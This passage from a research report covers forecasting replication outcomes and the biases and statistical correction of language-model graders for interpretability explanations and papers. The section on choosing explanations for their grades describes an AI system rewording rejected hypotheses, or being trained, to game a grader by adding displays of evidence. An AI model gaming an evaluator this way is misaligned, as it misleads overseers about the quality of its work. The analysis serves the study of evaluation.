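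The market's errors were mostly failures it missed. It predicted success for 25 findings that failed, whereas only three of the 31 findings it expected to fail replicated. By the measures used for reviewers of explanations, it had a recall of 53% (28 of the 53 failures) and a false-positive rate of 6%. The surveys caught 20 of the 53 failures. Participants were generally too optimistic, and their average forecast was just over a 60% chance of replication. Gordon and colleagues add that some of the failed replications may have been false negatives, which would make the forecasters look worse than they were.

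Forecasts were less accurate in a newer project, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), which used classic experiments on judgement and social psychology. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. Survey answers correlated at only 0.26, with a confidence interval that included zero.

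SCORE tried two methods on a much larger scale, collecting forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports success rates of 76% and 78%, each by the method's best-performing metric. Median accuracy was lower, at 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

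Mody and colleagues could check these forecasts against only 37 replications. With so few, an observed accuracy of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. If the 37 resembled SCORE's replicated claims as a whole, predicting success every time would have been right about 55% of the time, which is just outside that margin. People seem to have some ability to forecast replication, but it is modest, and SCORE measured it imprecisely.

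It is also unclear how much of this ability comes from expertise. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced forecasters.

### What a p-value already tells

Accuracy treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The Brier score takes the probabilities into account. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't:

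Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Answering 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. The score can also be split into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty measures the difficulty of the task and equals b × (1 − b), where b is the share of findings that replicate. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate findings that are likely to replicate from those that aren't. Calibration error is the mismatch between forecast probabilities and actual replication rates. If 30% of findings replicate, a forecaster who answers 30% for each one is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

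Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used this score to compare prediction markets with a formula that knows nothing about a paper except its test statistic. In their model, each finding has a true effect z, measured in units of its standard error, and a study observes z plus random noise. A replication of the same size is significant at the 5% level in the original direction with probability 1 − Φ(1.96 − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody observes z directly. But the published test statistics in a field, once corrected for journals' preference for significant results, indicate which values of z are common there. The forecast for a finding with a given p-value is an average over those values:

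P(replicates | p) = sum over z of P(replicates | z) × P(z | p)

A finding with a p-value of 0.05 has an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, a replication with the same sample size would succeed half the time. But estimates that only just reach significance are usually inflated by chance, so the true effect is probably smaller. Under the model, the chance of success is 25% for experimental economics and 10% for social science.

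Vu and Faridani then adjusted the formula for the sample sizes the replicators used and tested it on 70 findings that had market forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220, a difference too small to matter. The formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and the markets in social science (0.190 against 0.217). They tied in psychology at 0.243, barely better than predicting a 50% chance of replication every time.

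Participants in the markets had access to the original papers and the replication plans, and many knew the field. But if a formula can match their 73% accuracy using p-values alone, that accuracy is weak evidence that experts can tell sound research from unsound by following its argument. They may mostly have been reacting to the strength of the statistics. The social-science result suggests that they sometimes knew more than the statistics showed, but it rests on at most 21 findings.

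### Automated forecasts

SCORE also funded three automated systems, which Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*. Their methods included analysing the structure of a paper's arguments and running markets in which programs traded. The developers had many expert judgements to work with but few replication results, and they designed all three systems to predict the experts' assessments. The systems reproduced the distribution of those assessments moderately well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

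Mody and colleagues' human forecasters could distinguish successful claims from failed ones to some extent. Their AUC was 0.76 for both methods, meaning that a randomly chosen successful claim had a 76% chance of getting a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, compared with 50% by chance. So the automated systems, which were trained on expert judgements, had apparently learned to imitate those judgements without learning what made them informative.

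Earlier results were more encouraging. The 2019 talk described a model that was trained on 96 replicated studies and reached an AUC of up to 0.78 on new ones, about as accurate as prediction markets. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, says the newer results suggest some caution about such findings.

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone through its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams had to estimate the probability that each new claim would replicate. They received the text of the claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value, along with hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. SCORE had not yet published the outcomes for the first two rounds when teams submitted their forecasts, so a model could not have memorised them.

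| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry scored below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 50% every time. Before the second, the Center released the first round's outcomes as extra training data, and performance improved sharply. A preprint on the two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first and 63% in the second. Always predicting success would have scored 52% and 55%. Median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, still below the 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters achieved on their 37 claims. The best entries, however, matched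 or beat earlier attempts on some comparisons.

Entries did worse in the third round, which the Center for Open Science reported in August 2026. They still distinguished fairly well between claims that would replicate and claims that wouldn't. Of the claims they rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But their probabilities were less well calibrated, and the claims they were most confident about replicated much less often than forecast. The Center suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. There were only 41 claims, so chance could account for some of the drop.

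The Center wants entries to score consistently below 0.20 before it regards automated forecasting as a workable way to evaluate research. It promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026.

None of this shows what the strongest current language models can do, because teams could use language models, agents built on them or any other automated method, and the Center's reports on the three rounds don't identify which models the entries used. A separate Center for Open Science project is designed to test this by comparing language-model agents with expert teams on replications whose results are not yet known.

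### No such record for mechanistic claims

Forecasters of social-science replications can learn from a long record of past outcomes. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading programs on 402 replication outcomes. They described each claim by 41 features, including its statistics, authors, journal and funding. Even this record covers fields unevenly, with 351 of the 402 outcomes from psychology and economics and only five from education.

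No comparable collection of retested claims appears to exist for mechanistic explanations. It would have to contain hundreds of published claims about heads, circuits and features, each independently retested against a criterion fixed in advance. Interpretability instead has individual follow-ups, such as the experiment by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu that cast doubt on the "backup" label for many heads in GPT-2 small.

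Without a record, nobody knows what share of mechanistic claims would survive a retest. A reviewer that approved every published claim about attention heads would be right 90% of the time if 90% of them would survive, but wrong about most of them if only 30% would. The third round of the Center's challenge suggests that even a nine-point shift can upset calibration, and the uncertainty for mechanistic claims is much wider than that.

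The statistical clues don't transfer well either. A p-value helps forecast replication in psychology because many effects and samples there are small, so significant results are often due to luck. Luck matters much less in a study like the one by Wang and colleagues, who ran GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 sentences. A claim about head 9.9 is more likely to fail because the researchers chose a misleading baseline for an ablation or because the description fits only one kind of sentence, and a tiny p-value rules out neither problem. Sample size is more useful for feature labels, since a label that a model wrote after seeing a dozen inputs may easily describe a coincidence in those inputs.

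What counts as a replication is also less obvious. A researcher could rerun the original code on GPT-2 small, use a different method of ablation, try new sentences or look for the same mechanism in another model. SCORE made similar distinctions for social science. Repeating the same analysis on the same data reproduced the original result precisely for 54% of the 143 papers tested. When independent analysts chose their own reasonable ways to analyse a paper's data, 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion. The Center reports that such measures are only weakly related, so a reviewer that predicts one of them well may predict the others poorly.

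Tests are much cheaper in interpretability than in social science, where forecasts are attractive because replications are slow and expensive. The paper on SCORE's replications has 292 authors, whereas GPT-2 small is free to download and patching one of its heads is a short computation. For many claims about small models, running the test will take less time and money than building a forecaster good enough to replace it. Forecasts could still help to decide what to test first, particularly if automated reviewers' predictions of failure turn out to be usually right, as the markets' were.

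The same low cost would let researchers build the missing record. If 55% of claims survive a retest, researchers would need about 190 retested claims to distinguish a reviewer that is right 65% of the time from one that always predicts survival (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level). They should draw the claims at random from the literature, as SCORE tried to do, because the claims people choose to retest are probably more famous or more suspect than the rest.

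## Biases of model graders and what statistics can correct

Nobody has yet built a record of retested mechanistic claims, so most of the evidence on model graders comes from other tasks, such as rating chatbot answers and medical advice. That evidence is still relevant because a grader for explanations of attention heads will probably be a general-purpose language model with new instructions, and it will still have that model's biases.

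### From prompt to verdict

A model grader's prompt contains the text to judge, instructions and often a rubric, which lists criteria with a scale for each. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes grading as a function, verdict = J(x, C), where x is the text and C is the supplied context. If C contains no data from GPT-2 small, the verdict on a claim about head 9.9 can depend only on the claim's wording, the instructions and what the grader learned in training.

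*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which established the method, described three formats. In single-answer grading, the model gives one text a score. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to the prompt, as when GPT-5 compared an agent's write-ups with published explanations. Single scores take little compute, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the model. Pairwise choices are more stable, but 1,000 explanations make 499,500 pairs. The developer then has to combine the results, for example by averaging the criteria, counting how many comparisons each text wins or taking a majority vote among several models.

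Zheng and colleagues tested model graders on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.51, although it matched the human choice 85% of the time. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the humans and the model had each chosen the two answers equally often. The rest probably comes from ties, because the 85% excludes comparisons that the humans called a tie.

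Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labelled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar kappa on MT-Bench (0.49, against Llama's 0.47) but a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench. A grader can evidently be good at predicting which answer people will prefer even if it is poor at identifying the correct one.

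### Order, length and presentation

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers affects a model grader's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed each pair of similar answers to the graders in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

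Position bias varies widely among newer models. Norman and colleagues showed models each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering are "almost immune", but it tested multiple-choice and multi-document questions rather than grading. Norman and colleagues had predicted a bias below 5 points for three such models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's was that low.

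The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. When it compared text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in one.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't help, because a model that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B agreed almost perfectly (a reliability above 0.95), even though both models had a position bias of more than 10 points.

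Bias toward longer answers was once a serious problem. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a rephrased copy of the list before the original, which added words but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in their 21 models, with correlations below 0.011. But they studied natural differences in length under a single rubric, so deliberate padding might still work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

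A grader can also favor an answer because it displays signs of evidence. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) paired answers that had the same content, except that one also displayed source labels or blocks of evidence, so the correct verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not account for the effect. A grader might likewise favor an explanation of head 9.9 that keeps mentioning layer numbers and patching runs, whether or not the runs support it.

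Zhao and colleagues could remove this preference by rewording the instructions, but the graders then failed to detect real differences in quality. The researchers wrote pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of 100 such pairs. As the instructions to ignore citations became stricter, the graders stopped choosing the worse answer but increasingly declared a tie. A two-stage method worked better. One call to the model removed the citation styling but kept the reasoning, and a second call compared the results. Graders then picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

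### Preference for its own answers

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked its own answers as winners about 10% more often than human judges did, and that Claude-v1 picked its own about 25% more often. They considered this inconclusive because both models also favoured some competitors and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), among others, later reported that models do favour their own outputs. However, a model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is good.

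Ansari and colleagues got around this by having several judges rank the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question, and Ansari and colleagues calculated:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Self-preference is the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above the other judges' average ranking. It averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked low. A rubric with five criteria did not remove the effect. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

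Other results on self-preference are less clear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the raw scores that ten models gave to their own texts and to others'. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, whereas Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own wrong answer over an equally poor one from a model of similar ability. This comparison matters because a judge may accept its own wrong answer simply because it finds the question hard, in which case it will accept the other model's too.

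Answer quality cannot explain Ansari and colleagues' result, because every judge ranked the same text. The result could still come from errors that a model makes both when answering and when judging. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe will recommend it and then approve the recommendation. Familiar style may also contribute. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models rate text that is predictable to them higher than people do.

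For mechanistic explanations, the cause makes little practical difference. If a model is wrong about induction heads, it will repeat the error in its explanation and then approve that explanation when grading. Using another model as the grader helps only if that model doesn't make the same error.

### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

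| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because the best models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly all pairs of models, including weak ones, agreed more than chance would predict.

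*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model graders favour models similar to themselves. It measured the similarity of two models, on a scale like kappa's, by how much their answers overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce. Nine models then marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine were more lenient towards models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the graded models' actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%).

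Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The models in both studies are now old, and the trend may not have continued at the same rate.

A grader's errors can even reverse a ranking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove an extreme case for questions with two possible answers. If every model under evaluation is right wherever the grader is right, and on some other questions too, the grader ranks them in exactly the wrong order, because a model loses a mark for each question it gets right and the grader gets wrong. Similarly, a grader with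 an outdated view of a circuit would penalise explanations that improved on that view.

Shared errors limit the benefit of using a panel of models. If three reviewers each misjudge 20% of explanations and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of them (0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8), and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. If half of each reviewer's errors instead occur on explanations that mislead every reviewer, and the rest are independent, a majority of three is wrong on about 13%, and no panel gets below 10%. The Spearman-Brown formula would therefore overstate the benefit of adding models.

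In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote could not reliably identify which.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 hypotheses about a network's heads and features, and 200 of them are faithful enough for their purpose. A grader passes 80% of the faithful hypotheses and 30% of the unfaithful ones.

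| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Failed | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The grader passes 400 hypotheses, of which 160 are faithful, so a hypothesis that passes has a 40% chance of being faithful, up from 20% before grading. A fail is more informative, since only 40 of the 600 failed hypotheses (about 7%) are faithful. The grader judges 720 hypotheses correctly, fewer than the 800 it would get right by rejecting everything.

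These chances depend on how many of the hypotheses were faithful. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been faithful, the same grader would have passed 16 of them along with 294 unfaithful ones, so a hypothesis that passed would have had about a 5% chance of being faithful.

Although the grader passed 40% of the hypotheses, it is possible to recover the true share of 20% from its error rates. The pass rate is a mixture of passes from the faithful and unfaithful groups:

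pass rate = true-pass rate × true share + false-pass rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) = (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20

This helps someone compare two methods of generating hypotheses or decide how much of a database to believe. But it doesn't identify which 160 of the 400 passed hypotheses are faithful, so any particular one, such as the claim that head 9.9 copies names, still has only a 40% chance of being faithful.

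### Adding a few trusted labels

The correction requires the grader's error rates, and measuring those requires ground truth. Researchers usually use human verdicts as a substitute. For faithfulness, however, the labels would have to come from decisive experiments or from networks built to contain a known mechanism, and there may be only a few such labels.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, warn that the Rogan–Gladen correction is sensitive to noise when labels are scarce. In the example, measuring the false-pass rate as 35% instead of 30% would lower the estimated share from 20% to 11%, while measuring it as 25% would raise the estimate to 27%.

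Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take this uncertainty into account when certifying that a failure rate is below some limit. Suppose a laboratory wants to show that fewer than 25% of its explanations are unfaithful, using a grader with the same error rates. That grader flags 70% of unfaithful explanations and 20% of faithful ones. If exactly 25% were unfaithful, it would flag:

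0.20 + (0.70 − 0.20) × 0.25 = 32.5%

If the grader's error rates were known exactly and it gave a very large number of verdicts, any flagged share below 32.5% would be enough. Suppose instead that the rates are estimated from 100 labelled explanations, 25 of them unfaithful, and the grader then judges 10,000 others. To keep the risk of a false certificate at 5%, the method of Feng and colleagues lowers the threshold to about 25.6%. A laboratory would typically meet that threshold only if about 11% or fewer of its explanations were unfaithful. With the 100 labels alone, it would have needed to find 17 or fewer unfaithful explanations, which is easier. Feng and colleagues show that their test is better than the labels alone only when the grader is accurate enough, and this grader is not accurate enough.

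Prediction-powered inference, which Dorner and colleagues describe, combines labels and verdicts without estimating the two error rates separately. Count a faithful label or a pass as 1 and anything else as 0. Then:

estimate = average verdict on unlabelled cases + average of (label − verdict) on labelled cases

Suppose researchers label a random 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses and find that 20 are faithful, while the grader passes 40 of the same 100. The second term is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. If the grader also passes 40% of the other 900, the estimate is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Averaged over many random samples, the estimate is correct however biased the grader is, because the researchers measure the bias directly on the labelled cases.

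An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single sample. A weighted version limits this error by giving the grader's verdicts more influence the more closely they track the labels. For the grader in the example, the best weight is about one third. The table shows the standard error of each estimate, the typical size of its random error, with 100 labels and unlimited verdicts.

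| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 100 labels alone | 4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 3.7 points |

Two of the three ways of using this grader's verdicts are worse than ignoring them. Shen and colleagues propose another way, which keeps the estimated error rates within a plausible range. This adds a little bias but reduces noise, and in their experiments it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the data into groups.

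### Why a grader saves so few labels

The best result in the table is equivalent to having 120 labels instead of 100. Dorner and colleagues show where that figure comes from. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth, the verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the variation in the truth that the verdicts account for, and measuring the rest still requires labels. In the example, ρ² is 1/6 and the multiplier is 1.2, and more verdicts from the same grader cannot raise that multiplier.

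Their main theorem caps the multiplier at 2 if the grader is no more accurate at judging answers than the evaluated model is at producing them. The theorem covers pass-or-fail scores, labels on a random sample and any estimate that is correct on average without modelling how the grader's errors depend on the content. It also assumes the grader is right at least half the time.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader judges 95 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the grader flags all five wrong answers and its five errors are false alarms, so only half of its flags are real. That gives a ρ² of 0.47 and a multiplier of 1.9. If its five errors are all missed failures, it misses every wrong answer and saves no labels, even though it agrees with the truth 95% of the time. As both accuracies approach 100%, the best-case multiplier approaches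 2.

The theorem also applies when most items are bad, because swapping the names of the two outcomes leaves the correlation unchanged. The condition is then that the grader is no more accurate than always giving the more common verdict. The grader of the 1,000 hypotheses meets this condition because it is 72% accurate, while rejecting every hypothesis would be 80% accurate.

In experiments on MT-Bench and a large multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below 2 in nearly every case. The main exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher for a grader that makes fewer errors than the model it judges, and reaches 4 when the grader makes half as many. Checking an explanation may well be easier than finding one, particularly for a reviewer that can run experiments, so such a reviewer could save more labels than one that only reads.

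Choosing which texts to label can also help measure how well a grader agrees with people. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) compares the grader with several other models, which costs little, and picks a subset of texts on which their agreement is similar to their agreement on the whole collection. Human annotators then label only that subset. This required 32.5% fewer labels than random selection. But the method uses other models as substitutes for people, so errors the models share could make the subset misleading.

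### Choosing explanations for their grades

All of these corrections assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on labelled and unlabelled explanations. Shen and colleagues, for instance, assume that the same model produced both sets of answers. The assumption of equal error rates fails when someone uses the grades to decide which explanations to keep or how to train the system that writes them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* lists filtering synthetic data and providing training rewards among the current uses of grader verdicts.

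Return to the 1,000 hypotheses, and suppose the system rewrites each rejected hypothesis and resubmits it, with up to three attempts in total. It changes only the wording, so 200 hypotheses are still faithful and 800 are still unfaithful. Suppose also that each attempt has the same independent chance of passing as before. An unfaithful hypothesis now gets through with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 and a faithful one with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The grader ends up passing about 526 unfaithful hypotheses and 198 faithful ones, or 724 in total. Applying the correction with the old error rates gives:

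(0.724 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.85

The formula estimates the faithful share at 85% when it is still 20%. An explanation that passes now has only a 27% chance of being faithful, down from 40%. With five attempts, the formula gives 113%, an impossible share that at least makes the error obvious.

A grader's verdicts on successive rewrites would not really be independent, so random rewording would probably achieve less than this. Training could achieve more because it doesn't depend on luck. If displays of evidence raise the chance of a pass, a system rewarded for passes can learn to add them to every explanation. The original 30% false-pass rate was for explanations that nobody had optimised for this grader, and training could push it much higher. Checking the results with another company's model may not reveal the problem if both models respond to the same displays.

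New labels can correct the estimate. If researchers test a random 100 of the 724 hypotheses that passed, they should find about 27 faithful ones. They would need a new sample after any further training against the grader, because the explanations would change again, and so would the grader's error rates.

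## Finding flaws by reading the research report alone

In the most common form of automated review, a model reads a finished paper and returns comments, a list of errors or a score. It sees the paper's description of the methods and results, but not the code, the raw data or any experiments the authors left out. Human peer reviewers usually work from the same information. Researchers have tested human reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

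### Errors planted for human reviewers

In 1998, Godlee and colleagues published a trial they had run at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number found.

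In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them after the first paper had only a slight effect. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Finding the error may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or, like Mahoney's referees, they may have searched harder for errors because they already disliked it.

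Human reviewers in these two trials caught between 25% and 33% of serious errors. These figures don't measure how often reviewers objected to something that was sound.

### What counts as finding an error

Results for models vary much more, partly because the tests define success differently. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors in papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims, then altered passages so that one claim no longer held. *FLAWS* kept only the errors that a fresh copy of the same model failed to find, which left 713 papers with one planted error each.

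Five models read these papers and returned up to ten suspect passages each, in order of importance. An answer counted as correct if any passage matched one affected by the error. GPT-5 did best. Its first passage was correct for 9.0% of papers, at least one of its first three for 19.2%, and at least one of its first ten for 39.1%. Someone would have to check up to ten passages per paper to reach that last figure. The test was unusually hard, because the filters kept only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote, and a strong model had already missed the ones they kept. Recall would probably be higher on errors that had not been filtered this way.

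*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI Correctness Checker in which GPT-5 lists mistakes in a paper and a second call to GPT-5 removes those that look like false alarms. The researchers planted 90 errors, ranging from miscalculations to misuse of specialist concepts, in copies of five of their own papers, and did not filter out easy ones. The checker found 60.0% of the planted errors.

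They also measured precision, the share of flags that are correct. The checker raised 316 flags on 60 published papers, and the researchers confirmed 263 (83.2%). High precision is easier to achieve when there are many mistakes to find, and the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers it checked. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 of the 263 potentially substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of those 86 as substantive.

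Planted errors may differ from the ones scientists make. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) therefore used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server after finding a critical error. About half of the papers were in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 model named the authors' stated error within five attempts for 48.2% of the papers. An answer counted as correct only if two other models both marked it correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only marker, o3's score would have been 80.4%.

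The instructions a model receives also affect how many flaws it finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), models planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints. Three models then reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found.

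| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

For most systems, less than 10% of the flags raised on copies without planted errors were judged clearly false. Zubeldia and colleagues call this share a false-positive rate, although that term normally means the share of sound items that are wrongly flagged. The share of false flags was much higher for objections to mathematics, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems.

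Some of the rise from 39% in *FLAWS* to 81% here probably reflects a year's progress, but the newer test had no filter for difficulty, and its subtle errors include typos.

These results also don't show that models are better than people at reviewing. The *BMJ* reviewers read medical papers and wrote ordinary reviews, whereas Xi and colleagues asked their models specifically for errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) is closer to the human task. It used 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system found 27% of the errors, about the same share as the *BMJ* reviewers. The systems ran on open models, so stronger models might do better. But in some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its working notes and then left it out of the review.

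### Slips and bad inferences

Most of these tests cover slips, such as a wrong sign in a formula or a total that doesn't match its table. A paper without slips can still have a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design choices, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls or inadequate experiments.

Mechanistic explanations can contain slips, but bad inferences are probably the greater danger. In the case of the name-mover circuit, for example, later work confirmed the ablation result but cast doubt on the label "backup", which was an inference from that result. Checking the arithmetic would not have raised that doubt. Someone can also calculate an attention weight correctly and wrongly conclude that a head copies names, when attention shows only where the head reads from.

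*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested whether models can recognise flaws of this kind in plans for experiments instead of finished papers. A model reconstructed 1,858 plans from well-regarded machine-learning papers and wrote a second version of each with one flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. In some flawed versions, the metric no longer matched the claim. In others, the experiment changed a second factor along with the one under study, or left out the situation in which the proposed mechanism would matter, such as by testing a name mover only on sentences with one name.

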